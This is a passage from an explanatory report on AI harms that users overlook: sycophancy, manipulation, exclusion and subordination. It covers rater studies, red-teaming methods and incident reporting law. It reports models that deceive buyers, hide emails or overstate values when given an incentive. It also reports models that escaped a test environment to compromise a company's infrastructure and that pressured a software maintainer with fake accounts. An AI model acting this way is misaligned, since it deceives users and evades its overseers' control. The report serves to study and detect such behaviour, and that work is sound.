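Cheng's participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and half noticed no difference. One said that users who are stuck in their own heads are "following down the same path and don't notice". Participants still felt they had improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot, so their ratings were of some use.

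Meryl Ye, Robert Kraut and Steve Rathje have also found that users miss flattery that outside annotators flag. The annotators have no stake in whether the user is clever or right. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) points out that a chatbot usually flatters one person in private, whereas people who flatter their boss in a meeting do it in front of others who may see through it.

Some users do recognise sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed about 3,600 Reddit posts and 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. To test for it, users had put the same question to several chatbots, proposed deliberately bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, or pretended to be somebody else. Many called the flattery irritating rather than harmful. People who post about sycophancy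 have already noticed it, so the study can't show how many others miss it.

In Yu and Rau's (2026) *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, people judged replies at five levels of validation. Trust and perceived competence rose with validation at first, then fell. Raters may therefore reward moderate flattery even if they penalise heavy flattery.

### How a sycophantic ChatGPT passed its tests

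On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated chatbot flattered people, and OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the chatbot's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account, published on 2 May, describes what happened at each stage:

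- In training, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.
- Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
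- In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, the users seemed to like it.

OpenAI acted on the favourable A/B test results despite its testers' unease. The testers had noticed a symptom but described it as a matter of style. The users in the A/B tests either had not noticed the flattery or had not minded it.

Within a couple of days of the full release, OpenAI saw from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Perhaps this was because many more people were using the new version and could compare their experiences, while the A/B tests had recorded only totals of clicks and preferences.

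OpenAI made the mistake and also wrote the account of it, which says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the problem. The company did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested this directly. The episode is still good evidence that a system can get high ratings *because* of a harmful trait, but it is not evidence that people forgive machines more than humans.

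OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This change may help less, because people can stay satisfied with a flattering chatbot for weeks.

### Accurate answers and lower marks

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied how approval relates to accuracy by giving the model GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. The "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. The "soft" and "hard" sycophantic versions put more weight on supporting the user, and a baseline version had no special instructions.

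Naveed and Fain first tested each version without human participants. In one test, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. In another, they gave the model each side's account of the same dispute in turn and counted how often it told both parties they were not in the wrong.

| Version | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after pressure | Sided with both parties |
|---|---|---|---|
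| Objective | 53% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 54% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Soft sycophantic | 54% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Hard sycophantic | 54% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

All four versions did about equally well on neutral questions, so a test without pressure would have missed the difference. A rater who read only one side of a dispute would also see only a supportive reply. The contradiction appears only when someone compares the two conversations, much as hiring bias appears only across many applicants.

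Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policies with one of the versions. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard sycophantic one. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. The baseline and the sycophantic versions did not differ significantly on either measure, although their accuracy under pressure ranged from 59.6% to 8.7%.

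These people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and never saw the mistakes from the other tests, so they did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. They may have disliked how the objective version expressed disagreement, since the instructions changed its manner as well as its willingness to agree. The results still show that a developer can't use satisfaction as a substitute for accuracy.

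In a second experiment, 198 people each used one of the versions to improve emails they had written. Sycophancy did no detectable damage, as the final quality was about the same in every group.

### Telling people about the flattery

A developer could also warn people that a chatbot may flatter them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The chatbot was instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Participants saw either no label above the chat or one of three banners. The first stated only that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

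The plain AI label made no detectable difference. Both sycophancy warnings reduced people's moral trust in the chatbot, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and made it seem slightly less objective. The longest warning also lowered ratings of the quality of the chatbot's replies by 0.14. None of the labels significantly changed how strongly people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

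The title of Ibrahim and colleagues' paper is a little stronger than its results. They decided beforehand that an effect below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter. The margins of error for the two sycophancy warnings include reductions of 0.19 and 0.20 standard deviations in people's belief that they were in the right, so the warnings could still have a small but useful benefit.

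The drop in trust is encouraging for ratings because it suggests that instructions can make raters more critical of flattery. But every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, with no honest one for comparison, so we can't tell whether the warnings made people better at spotting flattery or just suspicious of any chatbot that carried a warning.

### Swapping the actor

Developers could show raters the same transcript with a human in the AI's place. Wilson and colleagues tried this in their second study, and it did not change raters' minds.

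Swapping the AI for a human employee is more useful for measuring leniency. A developer could randomly assign raters to read that either an AI or a human employee sent the email without approval, then compare how many in each group excused it.

Smaller gaps take more ratings to detect. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, a developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power) needs about 72 ratings per group if the gap is as large as the one for subversion. The gap across all six kinds of violation in Maninger and Shank's second study was much smaller, with 21.9% of answers excusing machines and 17.7% excusing people. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 1,400 ratings per group.

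These figures assume that every rating is independent. If each rater judges ten transcripts and each rater's answers are slightly correlated (0.1), the 1,400 ratings needed per group rise to about 2,700, which takes roughly 270 raters. The developer also needs varied transcripts, because thousands of ratings of two scenes would mostly show what people think of those two scenes.

A gap between the groups' ratings doesn't show which group is right. A rater who answers "not wrong" may believe, as Véliz does, that a program can't do wrong. The developer mainly needs to know whether the system should act this way again, so the form should include that question as well.

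### Asking what happened first

A rating form could have raters record the facts before they judge the act. For the email, raters might first answer whether the user set a condition, whether the assistant met it and who could lose out as a result. They would then answer whether the act was wrong, whether the assistant should do it again and who was responsible.

The answers would help separate the four failures. A rater who says the assistant waited for approval has not noticed that it acted without approval. One who knows it didn't wait but sees nothing wrong has excused it. One who thinks the act was wrong but holds only the company responsible does not blame the assistant. The form should let raters choose more than one heading to help detect reclassification, so that ticking "poor service" does not rule out "ignored an instruction".

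Researchers don't seem to have tested this order of questions as a remedy. The experiment with the barking dog gives some indirect support, since researchers who were looking for tricks found far more of them than users busy with a task did. But asking whether the assistant broke a condition might also lead raters to see violations that aren't there, so a trial would need to include harmless transcripts to check for this.

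### Measuring what happens afterwards

Researchers have tested outcome measures more thoroughly. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Most discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had no chatbot.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people who used the neutral one. But they reported less satisfaction with their real-life social contact over the three weeks (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). A developer who looked only at ratings of each conversation would have concluded that the sycophantic chatbot was better for people.

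The difference in social satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered the measure as exploratory. People who used the sycophantic chatbot did not spend less time with others. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

Looking at what people do can reveal effects that quality ratings don't measure. When Cheng's participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering advice.

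Outcome studies are slow, and their results can conflict. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments by Rathje and colleagues that found the effect in its title, but people in the three-week study did not rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person. Developers also have to guess in advance which outcomes to measure. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude users suggests that asking people later is not enough, because those who had adopted a false belief mostly still believed it.

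### Recruiting people who stand to lose

Another proposal is to recruit raters from the groups that a system may harm. These raters may know things others don't, such as how a reduced rota affects someone paid by the hour. But recruiting them would not necessarily remove the leniency, since Bonezzi and Ostinelli found it in stigmatised groups too.

The person harmed by sycophancy is often absent from the conversation. If a chatbot persuades a user that they owe their sister no apology, the sister would be a much better judge of the advice than the user. Developers can't usually ask her, but they could ask raters to read the transcript from her point of view. This appears to be untested.

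Affected users may disagree with outsiders about what counts as harm. Noshin and colleagues found that some people dealing with trauma or isolation sought out affirming replies because the replies felt supportive. Raters who penalised all affirmation would ignore what these users value, but if they relied on the users' approval, they could miss a growing dependence on the chatbot.

### Do AI graders share the leniency?

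Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to grade other models, because this is faster and cheaper. Yu and Rau gave models the same six-item questionnaire about sycophancy as their human participants. The models reproduced the order of the five levels of sycophancy, but their scores were calibrated differently from the human scores. An AI grader could therefore correctly judge which of two replies is more sycophantic and still misjudge how much flattery is acceptable.

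Cheng and colleagues, and Naveed and Fain, also used AI graders to judge whether replies affirmed the user. A grader should be less swayed by flattery aimed at someone else, but one trained to imitate people's ratings may have learned their preference for agreement.

None of these studies tested whether AI graders excuse a machine more readily than a person. A developer could easily test this by changing "the assistant" to "the employee" in thousands of transcripts and having a model grade both versions. The test would need many different transcripts, because a model will give nearly the same answer each time it grades the same one.

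## How can red-teaming find harms that testers do not see as harms?

Red teams can find these harms by comparing many answers with each other or with a record of the facts, so no tester has to recognise the harm in a single conversation. Most exercises are better at finding single alarming answers. A chatbot that gives women slightly worse advice, or steers its users a little over several weeks, may never produce such an answer.

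Red-teaming means probing a system for harmful behaviour. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to Cold War exercises in which part of the US military played the Soviet enemy. Unlike raters, who judge the transcripts they receive, red-teamers also decide which conversations take place, so they can miss a harm by never starting a conversation that would reveal it.

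### Five chances to lose a harm

Suppose Rosa's employer had asked a red team to test the scheduling program before buying it. The team could have missed the retaliation at any of five steps:

1. **Scope.** The team decides what to test. If it tests only whether outsiders can break into the program, nobody looks at the rotas.
2. **Harm list.** The team writes down what counts as a failure. If the list includes leaked data but not retaliation, testers have no reason to file a complaint and see what happens.
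3. **Testers.** The employer picks engineers on salaries, who may not realise what losing 20 hours a week does to someone on hourly pay.
4. **Attempts.** Each tester asks for one rota, but the penalty appears only after a complaint, and only in the following month.
5. **Judging.** A reviewer sees a 16-hour week and has to decide whether it is a failure. It looks like a quiet month, and a reviewer who does spot the link may still excuse the program, as raters do.

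In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe how Microsoft's red team decides what to test. The team starts from the damage a product could do where people will use it, then works backwards to how that might happen. Its members play ordinary users as well as attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident, yet most safety research assumes an attacker, which Rosa was not.

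The Microsoft team encountered social harms more and more often but found them hard to measure. An attack on a security hole usually works every time, and the hole's severity is fairly easy to judge. When a prompt produces a biased answer, the team may not know how often that happens, why it happens or whether everyone would call it harmful. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their sex, sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. A male boss with a female secretary is unremarkable in one picture but would suggest bias if it appeared in 49 out of 50.

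### What the published lists cover

Gillespie and colleagues say that AI companies have mostly written their own harm lists, sometimes while their designers were still wondering what to look for. They compare this with the early days of social media, when platforms relied on their own employees to spot harmful posts and often underestimated the harms to women and minorities. Their essay reports observations by researchers at Microsoft and is not a survey of red teams. They concede that outsiders have no clear picture of which harms the companies neglect.

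Developers start testing for some harms late. OpenAI created new test sets for emotional reliance and mental health with an update to ChatGPT in October 2025, almost three years after the chatbot's launch. A year later, emotional reliance was one of six test categories for users under 18 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests.) The card also describes tests on self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. These tests look for a pattern in what the user intends, not in what the model is doing to the user.

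Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in the same month, covers a wide range of harms but tests them in different ways. Outside firms red-teamed the cybersecurity safeguards, one of them for about 74 hours. Anthropic tested for demographic bias with a standard set of quiz questions. In one, the model is asked whether a 78-year-old or a 22-year-old at a book club was forgetful, when the text gives no clue. The model correctly declined to guess on every question of this kind. That is reassuring about stereotypes, but it doesn't show whether a 78-year-old user gets worse advice than a 22-year-old.

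To test for manipulation, Anthropic had a version of the model with weakened safeguards run influence campaigns on a simulated social network. This measures how much the model could help someone manipulate the public, not whether it steers its own users. Anthropic judged the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were not real people.

A separate automated audit comes closer to testing for harms that people miss. One AI model probed Mythos 5.1 in about 2,100 scenarios, and another scored the transcripts on several dozen dimensions, including sycophancy, important omissions and support for users' autonomy. Anthropic lists very long interactions and languages other than English among the audit's blind spots. The scoring model was also an earlier Claude model, so it may miss some of the same harms as the model it was judging.

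### Who should test, and who should judge?

The best evidence on testers' identity comes from *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind exercise in which 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a language model to try to make it break its content rules. Each tester got generated instructions, which could specify the rule to break, the kind of use to imitate and the group to target. Other participants then judged whether the model had broken the rule.

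Judges found hate speech in 50% of conversations that targeted their own racial or gender group, while other judges found it in 41%. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judges from the targeted group objected more often to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Other judges seemed more likely to treat a refusal or disclaimer by the model as sufficient. Because there was no agreed right answer, the gap shows that judges from the targeted group were more sensitive but can't show whether they were more accurate.

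Testers who belonged to the group they were targeting were not significantly better at making the model fail. If a company can recruit only a few people from an affected group, these results are a reason to use them as judges rather than testers. But the instructions told every tester which harm to look for. Belonging to the group might matter more when testers have to think of harms that nobody has listed.

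Weidinger and colleagues also used disagreement between judges. When two judges disagreed strongly, a third read the conversation and both sets of reasons, then added a verdict, and the researchers kept all three. A majority vote would have hidden the judges' reasons. Some judges, for example, argued that the tester was to blame for tricking the model, although the form had asked whether the model broke a rule, not who was responsible.

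Even a large red-team exercise can miss what bothers real users. Weidinger and colleagues took conversations from three red-team exercises and conversations that users of a commercial system had flagged as bad, and sorted them all by topic.

| Source of conversations | Total | About advice or recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by real users | 3,165 | 954 | 30.1% |
| STAR | 3,976 | 52 | 1.3% |
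| An earlier Anthropic exercise | 3,767 | 20 | 0.5% |
| A public event at the hacking conference DEF CON | 3,883 | 16 | 0.4% |

Many of the flagged conversations may have been unhelpful rather than harmful, and STAR was designed to test other topics. Still, sycophancy and manipulation tend to occur when people ask for advice, and the red-teamers hardly ever asked for any. The Anthropic and DEF CON exercises gave testers fairly open instructions, but the testers clustered around topics such as crime and passwords instead of the subjects that users complained about.

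### Testing for exclusion with pairs

To find exclusion, testers need at least two conversations that differ only in the person's group. Suppose a company wants to use a language model to shortlist job applicants. The red team writes 400 applications and makes two copies of each, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The model assesses every copy separately, with these invented results:

| The model recommends interviewing | Pairs |
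|---|---|
| Both | 180 |
| Neither | 160 |
| Only the man | 40 |
| Only the woman | 20 |

The model recommends 55% of the men and 50% of the women. A language model can answer the same prompt differently on two tries, so some pairs would split even if names made no difference. But those splits should favour men and women equally often, in which case a result at least as lopsided as 40 to 20 would occur only a little over 1% of the time.

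The pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the team had put men's names on 400 applications and women's names on 400 different ones, chance alone would produce a gap of five points or more about 16% of the time. A tester who tried ten pairs by hand would have a 35% chance of never seeing the man come out ahead.

A red team will want to compare more than two groups. If it makes ten comparisons between groups on each of six tasks, it runs 60 tests. With the usual 5% threshold, a perfectly fair model would produce three false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95%. The result for women is therefore only a reason to investigate further. The team could divide the threshold by 60 to prevent nearly all false alarms, but the result for women would then no longer be significant.

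A better approach is to repeat every test that raised an alarm, using new applications. On average, only 0.15 of the three false alarms would survive a second round. With 800 new pairs, a real bias as large as this one would show up again about 95% of the time. (The first round may exaggerate a bias, since lucky results are more likely to pass, so a larger second round is worth the money.)

Testers compare how paired applications are treated, so they don't have to judge whether the treatment of any one application is wrong, and it doesn't matter if they are lenient towards machines. They can still choose the pairs badly. A name meant to indicate sex can also suggest class or age, and the test finds only differences between groups that somebody thought to compare.

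### Testing for manipulation with a hidden incentive

Testers can look for manipulation by giving a model a reason to mislead people and checking what it does against facts they already know. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models this way in six settings, with 13,590 runs in total.

In one setting, the model played a seller, and a scripted buyer asked it five factual questions. A program compared each answer with the product's record. In an example from Zaman and colleagues, the seller advertised a car as having 90,000 km on the odometer when the true figure was 150,000 km.

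In another setting, the model sorted 20 emails for a product manager. Its hidden instructions said that messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, would count against its performance. Zaman and colleagues measured how much more often it failed to pass on important messages about that topic than other important messages. A tester who wrote the emails can notice that a complaint is missing, even though the manager who never received it can't.

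Zaman and colleagues then ranked the models by how much they manipulated in each of the first five settings when their instructions permitted it. The model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least as a seller. The researchers compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average over the ten pairs of settings was 0.055, and four of the correlations were negative.

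With only six models, each of the ten correlations is very uncertain. The settings also measure different things. The debate score depends on how far a model shifts a jury's beliefs, while the score in a game about shared resources is how much a model keeps for itself. Low agreement between such measures is not very surprising, so it is weaker evidence that models have no general tendency to manipulate.

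A red team that tested Claude Opus 4.7 only on managing an inbox would have cleared it of manipulation. When its instructions permitted manipulation, it hid almost no emails, while four of the other five models hid many. But with the same permission, it overstated what a resource was worth to it in 30% of bargaining runs.

The details of a scenario also affect how often models mislead people. In the sales setting, product quality had a larger effect than the wording of the model's instructions. Testers who gave the model only good products to sell would have seen little misleading behaviour. In bargaining, penalties for lying had the largest effect, and none of the models lied when the instructions forbade manipulation. A team should therefore test a model with the instructions and rewards that real customers will give it, as well as with strict ones.

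These scenarios are short, and manipulation may take weeks. A red team could extend them by having testers return to the same chatbot over many sessions, with half the testers using a version that has no hidden incentive. It would record what testers believe and choose at the start and the end, because the earlier DeepMind study found that counting manipulative phrases is a poor guide to influence. Some evidence suggests that long conversations go differently. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes loosened a limit it had already set, although they were testing harmful requests from users.

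### Testing for subordination in a workplace

Subordination depends on what happens when somebody refuses, so a red team has to let people refuse. It could role-play a warehouse in which the AI assigns shifts and testers play the staff. The rules would give staff the right to turn down an unsafe task, appeal against a rota and report a hazard without losing pay.

The team would then choose half the staff at random to use these rights and compare everyone's hours over the following simulated months. If those who complained lost hours, the random choice would rule out the explanation that they were worse workers. The team would also ask the players whether they knew they could appeal, and whether anyone with the power to change the rota ever answered. This design is a proposal, and a short role-play can't reproduce the pressure of needing the wages. The scheduler would have to run on the employer's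 real records, since Rosa's program learned from similar records to penalise complaints.

Testers also need the right to refuse. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may be unable to refuse red-teaming work, and that confidentiality agreements can stop them from raising concerns publicly. An employee who plays a worker punished for complaining may be in a similar position in their own job.

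### Would a longer list distract from catastrophes?

Some people will object that red teams should spend their time on the worst risks. According to OpenAI's card, GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An attack on a hospital network may kill people, whereas an unfair shortlist can be corrected later. Testing for exclusion could do more harm than good if it leaves fewer hours to test for such attacks.

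This is a strong argument about experts' time. Few people can judge whether a model helps with a cyberattack, and a company shouldn't ask them to label pictures of secretaries. But the tests for exclusion and subordination need different people, such as shift workers, and a program can run most of a paired test. In a similar test on politics, Anthropic already uses an AI model to grade answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for opposing views. The two kinds of testing still compete to some extent for funding, because money moves between budgets more easily than expertise does.

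The two kinds of risk also overlap. A model might hide billing complaints from the person in charge to protect its score, and the same behaviour would be far more dangerous in a system that monitors a power station.

A longer list is a bad idea if the company adds headings without adding testers. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) warn in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Microsoft avoids some of this problem by dividing the work. Its red team explores unfamiliar harms and helps to define them, while partner teams run the standard safety benchmarks, which can incorporate the red team's findings. Once a red team has worked out how to test for biased shortlists, other staff can repeat the test on each new model while the red team looks for harms that nobody has listed.

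## Which harms reach incident reports, and which do not?

Incident reports mostly cover sudden, visible harms whose victims know that an AI was involved. Subordination, manipulation and exclusion usually lack at least one of these features, and many cases probably go unreported as a result. Some would not count as incidents even if someone reported them.

Like ratings and red-team findings, incident reports depend on an observer who recognises a harm, even though they come from real use and so ought to catch what raters and red teams miss.

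### From event to record

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a series of filters that a harm must pass through to enter a public database. The harm has to be detectable, somebody has to recognise it as an AI failure, and a record of it has to survive and reach a person who reports it. The report then has to reach the database and meet its definition of an incident. The list has no separate filter for whether an observer judges the harm to be wrong, although an observer who excuses an act has little reason to report it.

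With that step added, Rosa's case could drop out at five points. She has to notice that her complaint led to the cut in her hours, but she thinks they were cut because business is slow. If a colleague shows her the score, she has to decide that the cut was wrong, and people tend to be less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. She has to attribute the cut to the program rather than to her manager. She has to know who takes such reports and be willing to make one, having lost 20 hours a week after her last complaint. Whoever receives the report has to agree that it describes an incident. If half of the remaining cases got past each point, about 3% would reach the record.

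Incidents with an identifiable target reach reports much more easily. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI told both the public and the European regulator. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes another such case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

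### Eleven reports from a thousand shoppers

The bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues illustrates how few reports a hidden harm might produce. Per 1,000 people, the persuasive chatbot led to about 388 more sponsored choices than the search engine, and 223 people noticed bias. If 5% of those who noticed reported it to an authority, there would be about 11 reports.

The 5% is an assumption, but data on ordinary fraud give it some support. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, analysed three surveys sponsored by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and found that 4.8% of victims had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles consumer complaints. The surveys date from 2005, 2011 and 2017, so people committed most of these frauds, and low reporting is not limited to fraud by machines. The true reporting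 rate for the bookshop could well be lower, since the shoppers lost little or nothing.

Complaint rates also varied by type of fraud. Of people billed for something they had never agreed to buy, 61% complained to someone outside their family and friends, compared with fewer than 20% of those who paid for a fraudulent computer repair. An unexplained charge is easier to notice than an unnecessary repair, because few customers can tell whether their computer needed one.

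Reports of bias are also hard to interpret, because some people report bias even when there is hardly any steering:

| Version of the shop, per 1,000 people | Extra sponsored choices | Noticed bias | Reports, if 5% of those report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | (baseline) | 117 | 6 |
| Subtle persuasive chatbot | 183 | 146 | 7 |
| Persuasive chatbot | 388 | 223 | 11 |

A regulator would receive only one more report per thousand customers about the subtle chatbot than about the search engine. If each shop had a million customers, the gap would be too large to be due to chance, but the regulator could tell only if it knew how many customers each shop had.

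In Anderson's data, 30% of victims complained to the seller or manufacturer. At that rate, the shop with the persuasive chatbot would get 67 complaints, six times as many as the authorities would. But the shop chose to steer its customers, so it has little reason to pass the complaints on.

The people an algorithm excludes may be among the least likely to complain. Consumer Action's *Hardest hit consumers are underreporting fraud problems* (2018) describes an FTC study in which people in heavily Black areas were 44% less likely to complain about fraud, and people in heavily Hispanic areas 36% less likely, relative to how often fraud happened there. In Anderson's surveys, Latino victims also complained less than others, but the differences between racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant overall.

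### What the law counts as an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies only China and the European Union as requiring incident reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California and New York passed reporting laws later that year.

The EU's AI Act has a much broader definition than the two American laws. The current text, which a law firm has marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

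- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Exclusion fits the third result fairly well. The Act classes systems that target job adverts, filter applications or judge creditworthiness as high-risk. If such a system unlawfully gave women lower scores, the case would seem to qualify as a serious incident even though nobody was injured.

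Subordination fits the definition less easily. Systems that evaluate workers or allocate work according to people's behaviour are also high-risk, and Rosa's scheduler is probably one of them. But the cut to her hours would count only if it broke a law protecting fundamental rights or did one of the other listed kinds of damage. Most manipulation would also fall outside the definition, because buying a sponsored book, for example, does not seriously harm anyone's health or property.

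Companies can't always tell which incidents the definition covers. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) came out in September, and the Commission took comments on the draft until 7 November.

The Commission said then that providers of high-risk systems would have to report serious incidents to national authorities from August 2026. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cooley, those for uses such as employment and credit now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. Since the reporting duty covers high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect until those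 dates. Under a separate duty, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to only a handful of developers. They cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and neither requires public disclosure. Few companies that sell scheduling or hiring software will have to report anything under these laws.

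The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines AI incidents for monitoring purposes, and its definition imposes no duty on anyone. An incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to one of a set of listed harms. The OECD also records hazards, which could plausibly lead to an incident. The phrase "series of events" is useful for harms with no obvious date, such as manipulation over several weeks or a rota that slowly gets worse.

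| Definition | Subordination | Manipulation | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident | Only if it breaks a law on fundamental rights or does other serious damage | Rarely, for the same reason | Often, if the discrimination is unlawful |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Only as part of a catastrophe, security breach or loss of control | The same | The same |
| OECD incident | Yes, if it leads to a listed harm, even gradually | The same | The same |

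These entries are based only on the wording, and a regulator or court could read the EU's terms more broadly or more narrowly. A wide definition also does little to get unnoticed harms reported. The EU's rule covers exclusion best, but an applicant who receives only a rejection email cannot know that an incident took place.

### The European ban on manipulation

Manipulation has a rule of its own in the EU. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems outright, whether or not they are high-risk. The ban has four main conditions:

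1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

The persuasive bookshop chatbot plausibly meets the first three conditions, since it hid its aim and changed many people's choices. It almost certainly fails the fourth, since the average book cost $7.40. The text mentions significant harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator might argue that small losses to millions of customers add up, but that argument would be weak if the book suits the reader. A regulator is more likely to target a chatbot that steers people into bad investments.

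The first condition probably leaves out most sycophancy. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, for example, emerged from training, and it is doubtful whether a technique that nobody intended can be "purposefully" manipulative.

The harm threshold makes some sense, because without it the ban might cover a good deal of ordinary advertising. But a regulator who finds covert steering must then also measure the harm, and customers who feel happy with their choice are a poor source of evidence about it.

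### What the public databases contain

Two public databases collect reports of AI incidents from around the world. When Mengesha and colleagues checked in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, so people can submit a plausible complaint without first proving it.

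The OECD's monitor takes its material from a news platform and uses language models to sort it. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles they happen to have read. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Its entries therefore depend on what journalists cover and on what a small group of people reads.

According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the AI Incident Database labels entries by sector, area of risk and type of harm, such as discrimination. Counting those labels would not reliably show which harms are common. Mengesha and colleagues judge that a case is most likely to be included if it is dramatic and plainly involves AI, like a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral or a fatal self-driving car crash. They give bias cases that reach the courts a moderate chance. They give a low chance to cases like a credit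 model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes, where no victim can afford to sue and no journalist writes about it.

Exclusion reaches incident reports mainly when somebody has already found it and gone to court. Manipulation is even less likely to be reported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that subtle persuasion and growing dependence rarely produce a single reportable event. Every incident it examined had been described by a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and no record included a child's own account. Subordination at work is usually slow too, and a rota that worsens over six months gives journalists little to report.

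Large companies attract more coverage as well. Incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies listed on US stock markets disclose to their regulator. OpenAI, which was not in the paper's sample, was linked to more incidents than any of the listed companies except Alphabet. The firm that sold the scheduler to Rosa's employer could harm thousands of workers without appearing in these databases.

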